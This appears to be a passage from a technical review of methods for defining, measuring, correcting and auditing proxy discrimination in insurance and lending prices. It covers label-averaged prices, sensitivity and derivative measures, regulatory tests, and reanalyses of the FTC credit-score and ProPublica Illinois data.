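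Their later paper deals with portfolios in which only some customers have given their group label. Fitting the model to those customers alone is simplest but wastes the rest of the data, so Lindholm and colleagues train a neural network that takes only the permitted covariates and produces a separate price for each group. Where the label is missing, the network also predicts it. The insurer then averages the prices, usually weighting them by the group shares among customers whose labels it knows.

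On synthetic data, this network was about as accurate as a conventional one when every label was available. It was clearly better when labels were missing, whether at random or not, and its advantage was greatest when most were missing. The drawback is that the insurer deliberately guesses the protected attribute of customers who did not disclose it, though only while fitting the model.

The insurer can also collect deliberately unreliable labels. Each customer could privately toss two coins and give a false answer only if both land heads. Three quarters of the answers are then true, and nobody can tell which. The covariance between the reported label and any other variable is half the true one on average (3/4 − 1/4), so the insurer can double it and recover the full regression. It needs more customers for the same precision, roughly four times as many if the groups are equally large.

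American mortgage lenders already have the information, because federal law requires them to ask applicants about race and ethnicity.

### Is it lawful to fit with the label?

The finished formula gives two people with the same covariates the same prediction, whatever their group, so it would satisfy a rule that forbids treating individuals differently because of race. But a rule that forbids any use of race in building the formula would block the remedy at its first step.

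Yang and Dobbie describe the second position as the mainstream view of the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. They quote the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who argue that merely considering group membership as a possible proxy is "a legal classificatory harm in itself". Yang and Dobbie disagree, arguing that the clause protects people from different treatment based on race and that their algorithms use race only to prevent such treatment. The common algorithms comply with the formal rule but still disadvantage Black defendants through proxies.

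Their argument is convincing about what the formula does to individuals but weaker about why someone built it that way. They wrote it in 2020, before the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based university admissions. An opponent could now say that the analyst chose the coefficients because of their effect on racial groups. The analyst could answer that the within-group coefficients are correct and that leaving race out distorts them. This answer is stronger when β reflects past prejudice than when it reflects real but unrecorded differences in risk.

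Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B lists characteristics, including race, religion and sex, that lenders may not use in statistical credit scoring systems. It is unclear whether "using" race includes fitting a model with it and then removing it. Tenev takes no position on whether this is legal and warns that using protected information, even to remove bias, may carry legal risks.

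A 2004 European directive requires that insurance prices not depend on sex. Lindholm and colleagues interpret it as a rule about which characteristics may set the price, so in their view sex may still be used to fit the model. They do not claim that their definitions match any particular legal system's, and they note that the adjustment may be legally unnecessary if no protected group is at a systematic disadvantage. The lawyers whom Žliobaitė consulted firmly preferred to remove the attribute altogether.

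### The gap that remains

The remedy does not remove the 14.5-point gap that education explains in the loan data. Lindholm and colleagues propose their price only to stop covariates from acting as proxies for the label, not to eliminate disparate impact. Someone who considers education suspect has to use residuals instead.

The correction also favours whichever group has the worse outcomes at equal covariates, regardless of which group has suffered discrimination. In the portfolio studied, that group is women, but if the labels were swapped, the same formula would lower men's premiums by the same amount. A regulator that aims to reduce a historical disadvantage should therefore check the sign of β before requiring the method.

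### Groups that barely overlap

Averaging over the label requires a prediction for every combination of group and covariates, including combinations that do not exist. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that records the type of college a customer attended. If one type is a girls' college, calculating the label-averaged price for its graduates requires the expected claims of nonexistent male graduates.

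If a women's college is the only single-sex college in the data, the insurer can give women a weight of 1 and price everyone as a woman. This fails if the data also include a boys' college, because no single set of weights works for both. The insurer could drop the college variable, or assume that women's claims differ from men's by the same percentage whatever college they attended. The assumption supplies the missing estimates, but nobody can test it, because no men attended the women's college and no women attended the boys' college.

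Groups with very few members of one label are more common than groups with none, and harder to notice. If a college has three male graduates among thousands, the software will produce a price for men without any warning, and the label-averaged price will weight that unreliable estimate by men's share of the whole portfolio. An additive regression hides the problem by applying the difference between men and women at other colleges, while a flexible model may produce almost any number. An analyst can look for such cases by predicting the label from the covariates and checking how many people have a predicted probability close to 0 or 1. The covariates are most informative about the label for these people, so the correction is least reliable where the potential for proxy discrimination is greatest.

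## Measuring how much proxy discrimination a model contains

A company or regulator deciding whether to correct a model needs to know how large its proxy effect is. The gap between the groups' average predictions is easy to measure, but it can be large when a model has no proxy effect and zero when the effect is strong.

### Disparity without proxies, and proxies without disparity

Demographic disparity is any statistical dependence of predictions on group membership. Proxy discrimination, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) define it in *What is fair?*, concerns how a price is calculated. They imagine two insurers with the same mix of covariates, the same mix of groups and the same costs for each type of customer, which differ only in how covariates and groups are associated. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives the same prices at both insurers.

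In the first example, the women in an insurance portfolio are 35 years old on average and the men are 45, with a standard deviation of 10 years in each group. Expected claims equal a customer's age, so the insurer charges each customer a price equal to their age. Men pay 10 more on average, but the price contains no proxy effect because sex does not change expected claims at a given age.

Their second example has two covariates and a protected attribute measured on a continuous scale. All three follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 2, and each pair has a covariance of 1. Expected claims are 2x₁ − 3s. An insurer that leaves out s in effect replaces it with its best guess from the covariates, (x₁ + x₂)/3, and gets

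price = 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − x₂

This price is independent of s, and so has no demographic disparity, because x₁ and x₂ are equally correlated with s and their effects cancel. But x₂ has no effect on claims once x₁ and s are known, so it is in the price only because it helps predict s. The label-averaged price, 2x₁, has no proxy effect but rises with s on average.

Both portfolios are unrealistic, but they prove that neither property guarantees the other. Adding more group tests does not help. Lindholm and colleagues construct a price that explicitly uses the group label yet passes all three tests: the price is independent of the group overall, the price is independent of the group among people with equal claims, and claims are independent of the group among people with equal prices.

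### Why equalising averages can introduce proxies

If the insurer charging 2x₁ has to remove the disparity without using s, it can subtract 2x₂, which cancels the correlation with s. But x₂ doesn't help predict claims once x₁ and s are known, so the insurer has added a pure proxy to a price that had none.

The same thing happens in any additive model where legitimate covariates explain part of the gap between groups. When the model doesn't use the group label, prices that avoid proxies still vary with the covariates as costs do within each group, though perhaps less strongly, so some of the gap remains. An insurer that wants equal average prices across groups must either charge everyone the same or use covariates as proxies for group membership.

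An insurer that is allowed to use the label has other options, but these may count as direct discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues test two of them on a health portfolio. Expected claims equal age, with 20 added for women aged 20 to 40 because of births and 10 subtracted for men. The women are again 10 years younger than the men on average.

One option is to add five years to every woman's age and subtract five from every man's before fitting the model. As with the residuals used for suspect covariates, adjusted age is unrelated to sex, but men and women of the same age pay different prices. The effect on accuracy depends on who the customers are. When men were the older group, the adjustment lowered the average squared error from 197 to 163 compared with leaving out sex. When the researchers made women the older group, it raised the error from 197 to 291.

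The other option adjusts finished prices according to each person's rank within their own group. A 30-year-old woman and a 50-year-old woman both have expected claims of 50, the younger because of births and the older because of age, so they get the same discount. This is hard to justify to customers if the discount is meant to share the cost of births.

### Distance from the nearest acceptable price

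Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, give each of the two problems its own score. For demographic disparity they use an existing measure:

disparity = variance of the groups' average prices / variance of all prices

With two groups, this equals the association that (ε, δ)-proxy use assigns to a whole model.

Their score for proxy discrimination is new. They start with a set of acceptable prices, which for two groups have the form

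acceptable price(x) = c + v₀ × prediction(x, s = 0) + v₁ × prediction(x, s = 1)

The predictions come from the full regression. The constant c can be any number, but the weights v₀ and v₁ cannot be negative or add up to more than 1. All three must be the same for every customer. If c is zero and the weights add up to 1, the result is a label-averaged price. If the weights add up to less than 1, the result is a blend of a label-averaged price and a flat price, which the researchers accept because charging everyone the same cannot discriminate by proxy. With more than two groups, each group has its own weight.

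The score is the squared distance from the actual price to the nearest acceptable one, as a share of the variance in prices:

PD = minimum over c, v₀ and v₁ of the average of (price − acceptable price)² / Var(price)

An analyst can calculate it in three steps:

1. Fit the full regression to past claims and predict each customer's cost as a member of each group.
2. Regress the actual prices on these predictions, with an intercept and the limits on the weights.
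3. Divide the variance of the residuals by the variance of the prices.

The method requires the model's prices but not the formula behind them, so an analyst can use it on a secret model. It also requires claims data and group labels for at least some customers. A regulator without claims data would need another method, such as a conditional parity test.

PD is zero exactly when the price belongs to the acceptable set. For a restricted prediction, this happens if the covariates are unrelated to the group or if the group label does not change expected claims. PD is 1 if the prices vary but are uncorrelated with the predicted costs for every group.

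### Two small examples

In the loan data, the full regression is 10 + 30x + 10s, where x is 1 for low education. Every acceptable estimate therefore has a slope of at most 30 on education. The restricted regression is 12.5 + 35x, and the nearest acceptable estimate is 15.5 + 30x. The restricted estimate is 2 points above the nearest acceptable one for the 60 percent of borrowers with little education and 3 points below it for the rest. The average squared distance is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9, or 6. The variance of the restricted estimates is 294, so PD is 6/294, or 0.020.

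The disparity score is 0.242 for both the restricted and the nearest acceptable estimates because both depend only on education, so the score cannot be used to detect the correction.

The square root of PD is easier to interpret than PD itself. Here it is 1/7, the share of the education slope that comes from the missing label (5 out of 35). In Žliobaitė's salary example the share is 28/128, so PD is 0.048.

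PD can be lenient, as the small health insurance portfolio shows. Ignoring sex gives smokers a surcharge of 53.4 claims per 1,000 policies, although smoking adds only 26.9 among women and 7.2 among men. The nearest acceptable price uses only women's rates, because they allow the largest surcharge for smoking. This leaves an excess of 26.5 claims, so PD is (26.5/53.4)², or 0.25. Comparison with the label-averaged price, which allows a surcharge of only 16.0, would give 0.49. PD therefore measures the least proxy discrimination consistent with the price. Lindholm and colleagues do not recommend the nearest price as a correction, because its weights depend on how covariates and groups are associated in the portfolio.

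### Where the score goes wrong

PD misses proxy effects that weaken a covariate's slope. When Žliobaitė's immigrants and natives exchange their education levels, the restricted slope falls to 72, compared with 100 within each group. PD is zero because the restricted predictions count as an acceptable blend of the within-group predictions and a flat salary, yet leaving out ethnicity still costs immigrants 73 relative to natives. Lindholm and colleagues give a similar example that also scores zero. They mention a stricter version for restricted predictions, in which c is zero and the weights add up to 1. It would give the exchanged salaries a score of (28/72)², or 0.15.

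PD can also be positive for reasons unrelated to any group. Some insurers charge more to customers who are unlikely to switch, and PD counts such differences if they don't follow expected costs. In an additive model, a uniform mark-up of 20 percent on label-averaged prices also raises PD from zero to (0.2/1.2)², or 0.028. The researchers state that multiplying all prices by a positive constant leaves PD unchanged, but their example contradicts this. It gives a price of 0.5 + 2x a PD of 1/4 and a price of 3x a PD of 4/9, although the second price is the first multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by a constant. An auditor should therefore remove general mark-ups before calculating PD.

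### Which covariates are responsible

To find the source of the proxy effect, Lindholm and colleagues take each customer's distance from the nearest acceptable price and ask how much of its variance a covariate accounts for. They do this in three ways:

- The first-order share is the variance that the covariate explains alone.
- The total share is the variance that the other covariates cannot explain without it.
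- The Shapley value averages what the covariate adds over every order in which an analyst could introduce the covariates.

The first-order share, total share and Shapley value are all divided by the variance of prices, and the Shapley values add up to PD. The three measures differ when, for example, two covariates are identical and either could explain the whole effect. Each covariate then has a first-order share equal to PD, a total share of zero and a Shapley value of half of PD.

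### Ethnicity in a car insurance portfolio

Their case study uses one year of data, from around the turn of the century, from a multinational insurer, covering 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded ethnicity to monitor who bought its policies but did not use it in pricing. The published data identify the five ethnic groups only by number. Group 1, about 9 percent of the portfolio, made 36 claims per 100 policy-years, while the other groups each made between 23 and 26.

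The researchers fitted neural networks to predict claim frequency and scored three sets of predictions.

| Prediction | Demographic disparity | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity included | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Ethnicity left out | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Averaged over ethnicity | 0.0533 | 0 |

A PD of 0.00277 has a square root of 0.053, so the typical distance from an acceptable price is about 5 percent of the standard deviation of prices. The researchers judged this PD to be substantial after comparing it with the scores of deliberately distorted models. The effect was concentrated among young drivers in group 1, who had by far the highest scores, with a peak at around age 20.

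Covariate 17, whose meaning the insurer kept secret, had the largest first-order share and Shapley value. Its third level applied to 17.1 percent of group 1 and 0.6 to 1.8 percent of each of the other groups. These percentages imply that about two thirds of the drivers at that level belonged to group 1. Some of them had predictions 0.06 claims a year above the nearest acceptable price, in a portfolio that averaged 0.25 claims a year.

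Two other covariates had negative Shapley values, which must come from the approximations used to estimate them. Under Lindholm and colleagues' definition, the values can't be negative, because knowing one more covariate can never lower the variance explained. Lindholm and colleagues nevertheless interpret the negative values as a sign that the two covariates reduce proxy discrimination.

### A measure based on derivatives

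Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, measure how a restricted prediction changes when a covariate changes. They use each customer's profile twice, once to predict costs and once to guess the group:

prediction(x, x′) = prediction(x, s = 0) × P(s = 0 given x′) + prediction(x, s = 1) × P(s = 1 given x′)

When x and x′ are equal, this is the ordinary restricted prediction. Changing only x gives the direct effect of a covariate, and changing only x′ gives its proxy effect. The two add up to the total change. For a small change, the proxy effect is

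proxy effect = change in P(s = 1 given x) per unit of x × (prediction(x, s = 1) − prediction(x, s = 0))

In a linear regression, this is λβ, the excess in the restricted coefficient. It keeps its sign, so the measure is −28 for the exchanged salaries, where PD is zero. But it applies only to restricted predictions, while PD can be calculated for any price.

A category such as smoking can't change by small amounts, so Abootalebi and colleagues convert categories into numerical coordinates, move gradually from one profile to the other and add up both effects along the way. For the smoking surcharge of 53.4 claims, this method gives an answer between the other two if rates and probabilities change in a straight line.

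| Method | Part of the surcharge due to sex |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest acceptable price | 26.5 |
| Derivative-based measure | 34.9 |
| Difference from the label-averaged price | 37.4 |

Under all the methods, sex accounts for at least about half of the surcharge, but an auditor who reports a single figure should name the benchmark used.

Abootalebi and colleagues found only weak proxy effects in two real datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. In a public dataset of 100,000 motor policies, women's expected claims were 33 percent lower than those of men with the same covariates, and older customers were slightly more likely to be men. Their coefficients imply that each extra year of age adds about 0.09 percent to the price because age acts as a proxy for sex. Making the association between age and sex about ten times as strong also made the proxy effects about ten times as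 large, but the direct effect of age still dominated.

They suggest checking customers for whom one year of age changes the price by more than 1 percent and the proxy effect is more than a fifth of the direct effect. Using both thresholds avoids false alarms where the ratio is high only because age hardly affects the price.

The second dataset covered 172,559 European policies with eleven categorical covariates. The researchers changed one covariate at a time for 1,000 customers. The median direct effect was 9.6 percent of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24 percent. At the 95th percentile, the proxy effect was only 1.1 percent.

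### Predicting the group is not enough

A simpler check is how well the covariates predict the group. One common score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the European data, the AUC for sex was 0.62.

A high AUC shows that proxy discrimination is possible, but none occurs if β, the label's own coefficient, is zero. In the example where the insurer charges each customer a price equal to their age, age predicts sex with an AUC of 0.76, which is higher than in the European data. Yet the price contains no proxy effect. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of driving data so informative that sex adds nothing to the prediction of claims. Such data might predict a driver's sex almost perfectly without causing any proxy discrimination.

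A low AUC does not rule out proxy discrimination either, because it averages over everyone. In the car insurance portfolio, the third level of covariate 17 applied to only about 2 percent of drivers, so it can do little to raise the overall AUC, even though it is strong evidence of those drivers' ethnicity. Predictability is best used as a screening test, followed by an estimate of β.

### The cost in risk adequacy

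Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (October 2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, ask how much accuracy an insurer loses if its tariff reveals less about group membership. Wüthrich also co-wrote the PD paper. The 2026 paper assumes each type of customer has a benchmark price based on risk. A tariff is risk adequate if its premiums are close to these benchmarks, and its inadequacy is the average squared difference between the two. The paper's "inferential criterion" compares the mix of groups in different tariff classes. It is zero if every class has the same mix, and it does not depend on what each class pays.

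With two groups, the criterion equals 4Var(s) times the R² from predicting the label from the tariff class, so it is another measure of how well the tariff class predicts the label. The loan data show how it relates to the other scores, with the full regression's estimates as benchmarks.

| | Full regression | Restricted regression | Label-averaged | Same estimate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | 0.477 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0 |
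| PD | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferential criterion | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Risk inadequacy | 0 | 18.75 | 24.75 | 312.75 |

(The PD of the full regression includes direct discrimination, since it uses the label.)

Moving from the restricted to the label-averaged estimates raises risk inadequacy by 6, which equals the squared distance used to calculate PD. For a restricted prediction, the numerator of PD is therefore also the accuracy a lender loses by moving to the nearest acceptable estimate.

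Hansen and colleagues prove that perfect risk adequacy requires a minimum value of the inferential criterion, which is zero only if benchmark prices are independent of the group. In the loan data the minimum is 0.99, because each of the four benchmarks applies to only one group. If a tariff goes below the minimum, its inadequacy is at least

(smallest difference between benchmark prices)² / 4 × (minimum − actual criterion)

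when the insurer and the regulator consider the same population. For two education classes, this is 100/4 × (0.99 − 0.24), or 18.75, and the restricted regression achieves exactly that. No other way of grouping these borrowers with a criterion of 0.24 could do better.

These results do not contradict the PD score, but they make it harder to treat risk adequacy as a neutral standard. Hansen and colleagues take the benchmarks as given. If a benchmark includes the group label's effect, a price that avoids proxies counts as less adequate than one that uses them, even if that effect comes from past prejudice.

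They also separate the insurer's current customers from the population that a regulator wants to protect. This distinction matters for demographic disparity, which can change when an insurer attracts different customers, even if it never changes a price.

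## Testing real prices for proxy discrimination

An outside auditor can usually collect an insurer's prices, but not its pricing formula or claims records. Such audits commonly use two regressions. The parity test measures the price difference between groups that remains after controlling for legitimate covariates. The coefficient-shift test measures how much the coefficient on a suspect covariate changes when the auditor adds the group label.

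### The two regressions

Conditional demographic parity requires that people with the same legitimate covariates face the same prices, whatever their group. Auditors usually check only average prices, by fitting

price = a + cx + gs + error

The coefficient g is the gap between the groups at equal x, and its size depends on which covariates the auditor accepts as legitimate. In the loan data, the restricted regression produces a gap of 17.0 points, but the gap is zero once the auditor controls for education, because applicants with equal education get equal estimates. Any formula that leaves out the group label passes the parity test if the auditor accepts all of its inputs. The test can therefore detect only differences that come from inputs the auditor rejected or did not record.

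The coefficient-shift test compares the coefficient on a suspect covariate w in two regressions:

price = a + cx + dw + error

price = a′ + c′x + d′w + gs + error

The omitted variable formula gives the shift as d − d′ = λg, where λ is the coefficient on w in a regression of the group label on w and x.

### Credit scores and car insurance claims

In 2003, Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to find out whether credit-based insurance scores act as a proxy for race. According to its report, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the median score was at the 23rd percentile of all customers for Black customers, the 32nd for Hispanic customers and the 54th for non-Hispanic white customers. Adjusting for age, gender and neighbourhood income raised the Black median only to the 27th percentile.

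The commission's economists predicted claims costs with and without the scores, then repeated the comparison with controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2007) give the results for all four groups.

| Group | Change in predicted claims from using scores | Same change, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic | +4.2% | +3.5% |
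| Asian | −4.9% | −4.8% |
| Non-Hispanic white | −1.6% | −1.4% |

The FTC attributed the differences, 1.1 points for Black customers and 0.7 for Hispanic customers, to the scores acting as a proxy, and called this effect small. The proxy effect is about a ninth of the scores' total effect for Black customers and a sixth for Hispanic customers. The scores also predicted claims within minority groups, so they cannot be only a proxy for group membership.

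These figures reflect both the scores' coefficient and changes in other coefficients. Adding the scores weakened the effects of having a low liability limit or being a new customer. Asian and Hispanic customers were often new customers with low limits, so their predicted risk fell for a reason unrelated to their own scores.

The commission also tried to build a fairer score. It fitted one version with controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income and another on white customers only, much like the two remedies that Yang and Dobbie later tested on bail decisions. A third version gave less weight to credit variables that differed greatly between groups. None narrowed the differences between groups while still predicting claims well. This would be expected if only a small part of the difference came from a proxy effect.

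The data covered 2000 and 2001 and came from five insurers with 27 percent of the market, according to a statement published by the FTC (2007). Insurance Journal's *Consumer, Civil Rights Groups* (2007) reported that consumer groups had accused the industry of handpicking the data. Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the five commissioners, dissented, and insideARM's *Minorities Have Lower Credit Scores* quotes her as distrusting "the integrity of the underlying data set". These objections cast more doubt on the study's exact figures than on its method, which researchers could repeat with more complete data.

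### Colorado's draft rule

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or algorithms based on them, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a testing rule for life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* sets out four steps:

1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
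2. Regress approvals and premiums on the estimated group. The insurer may control for policy type, amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Continue only if a difference is statistically significant and amounts to at least 5 percentage points in approvals or 5 percent in premiums.
4. Regress the outcome on every underwriting variable, with and without the estimated group, and compare the coefficients on the external data.

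In the last step, any difference in the coefficient on an external variable, such as a credit score or home ownership, makes that variable "unfairly discriminatory", and the insurer has to fix the problem. The draft sets no minimum size for the difference and does not require it to be statistically significant. Even a column of random numbers would normally fail, because its coefficient would change at least slightly. A small insurer could avoid this step if it had too few customers for a real difference to reach significance in step 3.

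Life insurers proposed an alternative test in June 2024. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, report that it would control for the output of the insurer's own model. This could hide proxy discrimination. If premiums follow the model's score, customers with equal scores pay equal premiums, so the test finds no gap however the model treats each group.

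Colorado had not adopted a test for life, car or health insurers by June 2026. Until it does, insurers need not describe such testing in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. They must still follow the state's governance and risk management rules, which Colorado extended from life insurance to car and health insurance in October 2025. The regulator can demand evidence of compliance from car and health insurers from July 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). In April 2025, the regulator was working towards a car insurance test. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) comments on the regulator's template for the data insurers would supply.

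New York's regulator issued guidance in July 2024 that gives insurers more discretion. According to Xin and colleagues, it encourages insurers to assess outcomes numerically but does not prescribe a method. Insurers may infer customers' group membership and do not have to collect more data on it.

### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

The most detailed public test of real prices uses data published in 2017 by ProPublica, a non-profit news organization. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* reported that some large insurers in four states charged minority neighbourhoods up to 30 percent more than other areas with similar accident costs. In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10 percent more, according to Mic's *Car insurance premiums higher in minority neighborhoods than in white areas*.

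Huang and Hooker reanalysed the Illinois data in May 2026. The data give each insurer's annual liability premium in 923 zip codes for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the zip codes, at least half of the residents are not white. Premiums averaged $482 in these zip codes, 35.5 percent more than the $356 average elsewhere. The state's figure for average losses per insured vehicle was only 11.6 percent higher in these zip codes than elsewhere.

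For each insurer, Huang and Hooker regressed the logarithm of the premium on the logarithm of the state's loss figure, an indicator for Chicago and an indicator for majority-minority zip codes. Premiums were 9 to 43 percent higher in majority-minority areas after these controls. At the overall average premium of $370, that is $34 to $158 a year. Controlling for Chicago assumes that living there is a legitimate reason for a higher price, which some people would dispute.

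They judged the gaps by equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation. The test starts by assuming that the gap is too large, and an insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within a set tolerance. If the interval is too wide to decide, the verdict is "insufficient information". Under an ordinary significance test, which assumes no gap at the start, an insurer can pass because the data are too sparse to reveal one.

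Huang and Hooker required the gap to stay within 5 percent of the average premium, or $18.51, and the ratio of the two groups' prices to stay between 0.8 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, but 17 failed only the dollar limit because the confidence intervals for their ratios lay within the allowed range. That range comes from the 80 percent rule in employment law, so an auditor who used only that rule would have cleared half of the insurers.

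For the coefficient-shift test, the covariate under suspicion was the state's loss figure. Its coefficient fell by 6.6 to 22.2 percent when Huang and Hooker added the minority indicator. They found the shift statistically significant for all 34 insurers and flagged the 16 for which it exceeded 10 percent, a threshold they chose themselves. (Their text twice gives the number as 17, but their tables list 16.)

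### Why ordinary standard errors fail

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. The usual formula assumes that a regression's errors are random and have the same spread for every customer. But an insurer quotes the same customer the same price every time, so the errors come from the parts of its formula that the auditor's simpler regression misses, such as a surcharge for one district. These errors may be larger in minority areas.

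Huang and Hooker therefore replace the usual formula with the "sandwich" formula:

usual variance = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

sandwich variance = (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹

X is the table of covariates, xᵢ holds the covariates for zip code i, rᵢ is the error there, and σ² is the average squared error. The usual formula uses the same σ² for every zip code. The sandwich formula combines each squared error with the covariates of the zip code where it occurred, so it accounts for errors that are larger in minority areas.

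In the Illinois data, the sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so no simple rule of thumb could correct them. But all 34 of the insurers' gaps were large enough to be significant with either set of standard errors.

The correction matters much more for the coefficient shift, whose variance is

Var(d − d′) = Var(d) + Var(d′) − 2Cov(d, d′)

According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice treats the two regressions as independent and leaves out the covariance term. But both regressions use the same prices, so their coefficients vary together almost perfectly. Including the covariance made the standard errors 92 percent smaller on average, which implies a correlation of about 0.99 if the two coefficients are equally precise. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, this correction raised the shift from 1.34 standard errors to 15.73. Without it, no insurer's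 shift was significant.

They attribute the correlation to fixed prices, but it would also arise with random outcomes such as claims, because any two regressions on the same data share much of their error. An auditor of claims data therefore needs the covariance term too.

### The insurers' objection

The insurance industry and the insurance regulators of Illinois and California rejected ProPublica's findings, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica Report Alleges Auto Insurers Overcharge Minorities* (2017). One objection was that the state's loss figure is a poor measure of each insurer's risk. The figure pools all insurers' customers and covers 2012 to 2014, while the premiums are from 2017.

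The regressions give this objection some support. Huang and Hooker's figures imply that premiums were only about 1 to 3 percent higher where the state's loss figure was 10 percent higher. Either the insurers paid little attention to local losses, or the state's figure measures their losses badly. In the second case, the regression adjusts too little for risk, and some of the remaining risk appears as a gap between groups.

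Assuming that premiums should rise in full proportion to losses puts a rough limit on this error. The 11.6 percent difference in losses between the two kinds of area would then account for about all of the smallest gaps, 9 or 10 percent, but less than a third of the largest, 43 percent. Random errors in the loss figure therefore cannot explain the largest gaps. To explain them, the figure would have to understate an insurer's losses specifically in minority areas, and the insurer could check that against its own claims.

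Huang and Hooker present the data as an illustration of their method and draw no conclusions about intent. The quotes are for one careful driver, so they cannot show what residents of these zip codes actually pay.

### What a coefficient shift can show

The 16 flagged insurers do not necessarily use location as a stand-in for race. Under the omitted variable formula, the shift is λg, which is non-zero whenever the group label is associated with the covariate and helps to predict the price.

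Suppose an insurer measures traffic on every street and charges for it because traffic causes crashes. The auditor has no traffic data, and traffic is heavier in minority areas even where the state's loss figure is the same. When the auditor adds the minority indicator, the regression will show a price gap and the coefficient on the loss figure will shift. An insurer that deliberately overcharged minority areas could produce the same results.

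In the Illinois audit, the shift gives almost no information beyond the parity test. λ depends only on the zip codes, and every insurer has quotes for the same 923, so λ is the same for all of them, about 0.092 based on the published figures. Each insurer's shift is therefore about 0.092 times its parity gap, with both measured in logarithms. The flags differ from the ranking by gap only because an insurer is flagged when its shift exceeds 10 percent of its original coefficient on losses.

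| Insurer | Gap after controls | Coefficient on losses | Shift | Relative shift | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm Mutual | 25% ($92) | 0.28 | 0.020 | 7.4% | No |
| USAA Casualty | 9.5% ($35) | 0.07 | 0.008 | 11.5% | Yes |

USAA Casualty has the second-smallest gap of all 34 insurers. The test flags it because its prices hardly vary with the state's loss figure, so even a small shift is a large share of the coefficient. State Farm's gap is more than twice as large, but the test does not flag it.

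The covariate is also an odd choice. It measures losses, not location, and nothing in the data shows that any insurer used it. The parity test treats it as legitimate, while the shift test treats it as suspect. Huang and Hooker chose it because the public data contain no other rating variable.

The significance of the shifts also looks exaggerated. The method treats the zip codes as a random sample, and the difference in average losses between the two kinds of area is only about three standard errors from zero. A shift that depends on this association cannot reliably be 15 standard errors from zero. All 34 shifts would probably remain significant at the 5 percent level, but they all depend on the same fact about Illinois, so they are not 34 separate findings.

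When the auditor knows every input, the test can instead fail to detect redlining. In the loan data, redlining raises the restricted regression's coefficient on low education from 30 to 35, but applying the test to the lender's predictions does not reveal this effect.

| Outcome in the auditor's regression | Coefficient on low education | Coefficient with group added | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual defaults | 35 | 30 | 5 |
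| Restricted regression's predictions | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Label-averaged predictions | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The predictions are an exact function of education, so the group label has nothing left to explain. The redlining effect appears only when the outcome is what actually happened to the borrowers. The FTC used claims and could therefore detect a proxy effect of this kind, whereas an audit of prices alone cannot. (The sensitivity-based measure of Lindholm and colleagues also needs claims.)

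Colorado's draft has this problem because its final step regresses premiums on every underwriting variable. If an insurer calculated premiums by adding up an amount for each variable, the regression would reproduce its formula exactly. Adding race would change no coefficient, and the insurer would pass no matter how strong the redlining effect was. An insurer that multiplied its factors together would almost certainly fail, because a linear regression would not fit its formula and adding race would change the coefficients slightly. The test result would therefore depend more on the form of the formula than on whether it contained proxies.

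Even a valid test needs a threshold for deciding which effects are large enough to flag. The FTC found an effect that made up about 11 percent of the scores' impact on Black customers and 17 percent of their impact on Hispanic customers, and called it small. Huang and Hooker's 10 percent rule would flag shares of that size, although the two measures are not identical.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

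Insurers rarely record race, and American lenders generally may not ask about it except for mortgages. Auditors therefore often estimate it by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address:

P(group given surname and area) ∝ P(group given surname) × P(area given group)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If an area is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents, a person with that surname who lives there has a 91 percent chance of being Black. If the two rates were reversed, the chance would be 9 percent. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false if relatives live near one another. The version in Colorado's draft, BIFSG,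 also uses first names.

According to Xin and colleagues, federal authorities relied on estimates of this kind in a series of car loan cases, starting with an $80 million order against Ally Bank in 2013. A report by Republican staff in the House of Representatives dismissed the approach as "junk science".

Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million licensed drivers from North Carolina's voter file, which records self-reported race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and gender in the same zip code, with a standard car, driving record and credit rating. They then assigned each voter to the most probable group. The assignment was correct for 81 percent of voters, but it labelled only 65 percent of Black voters as Black and mislabelled 32 percent as white.

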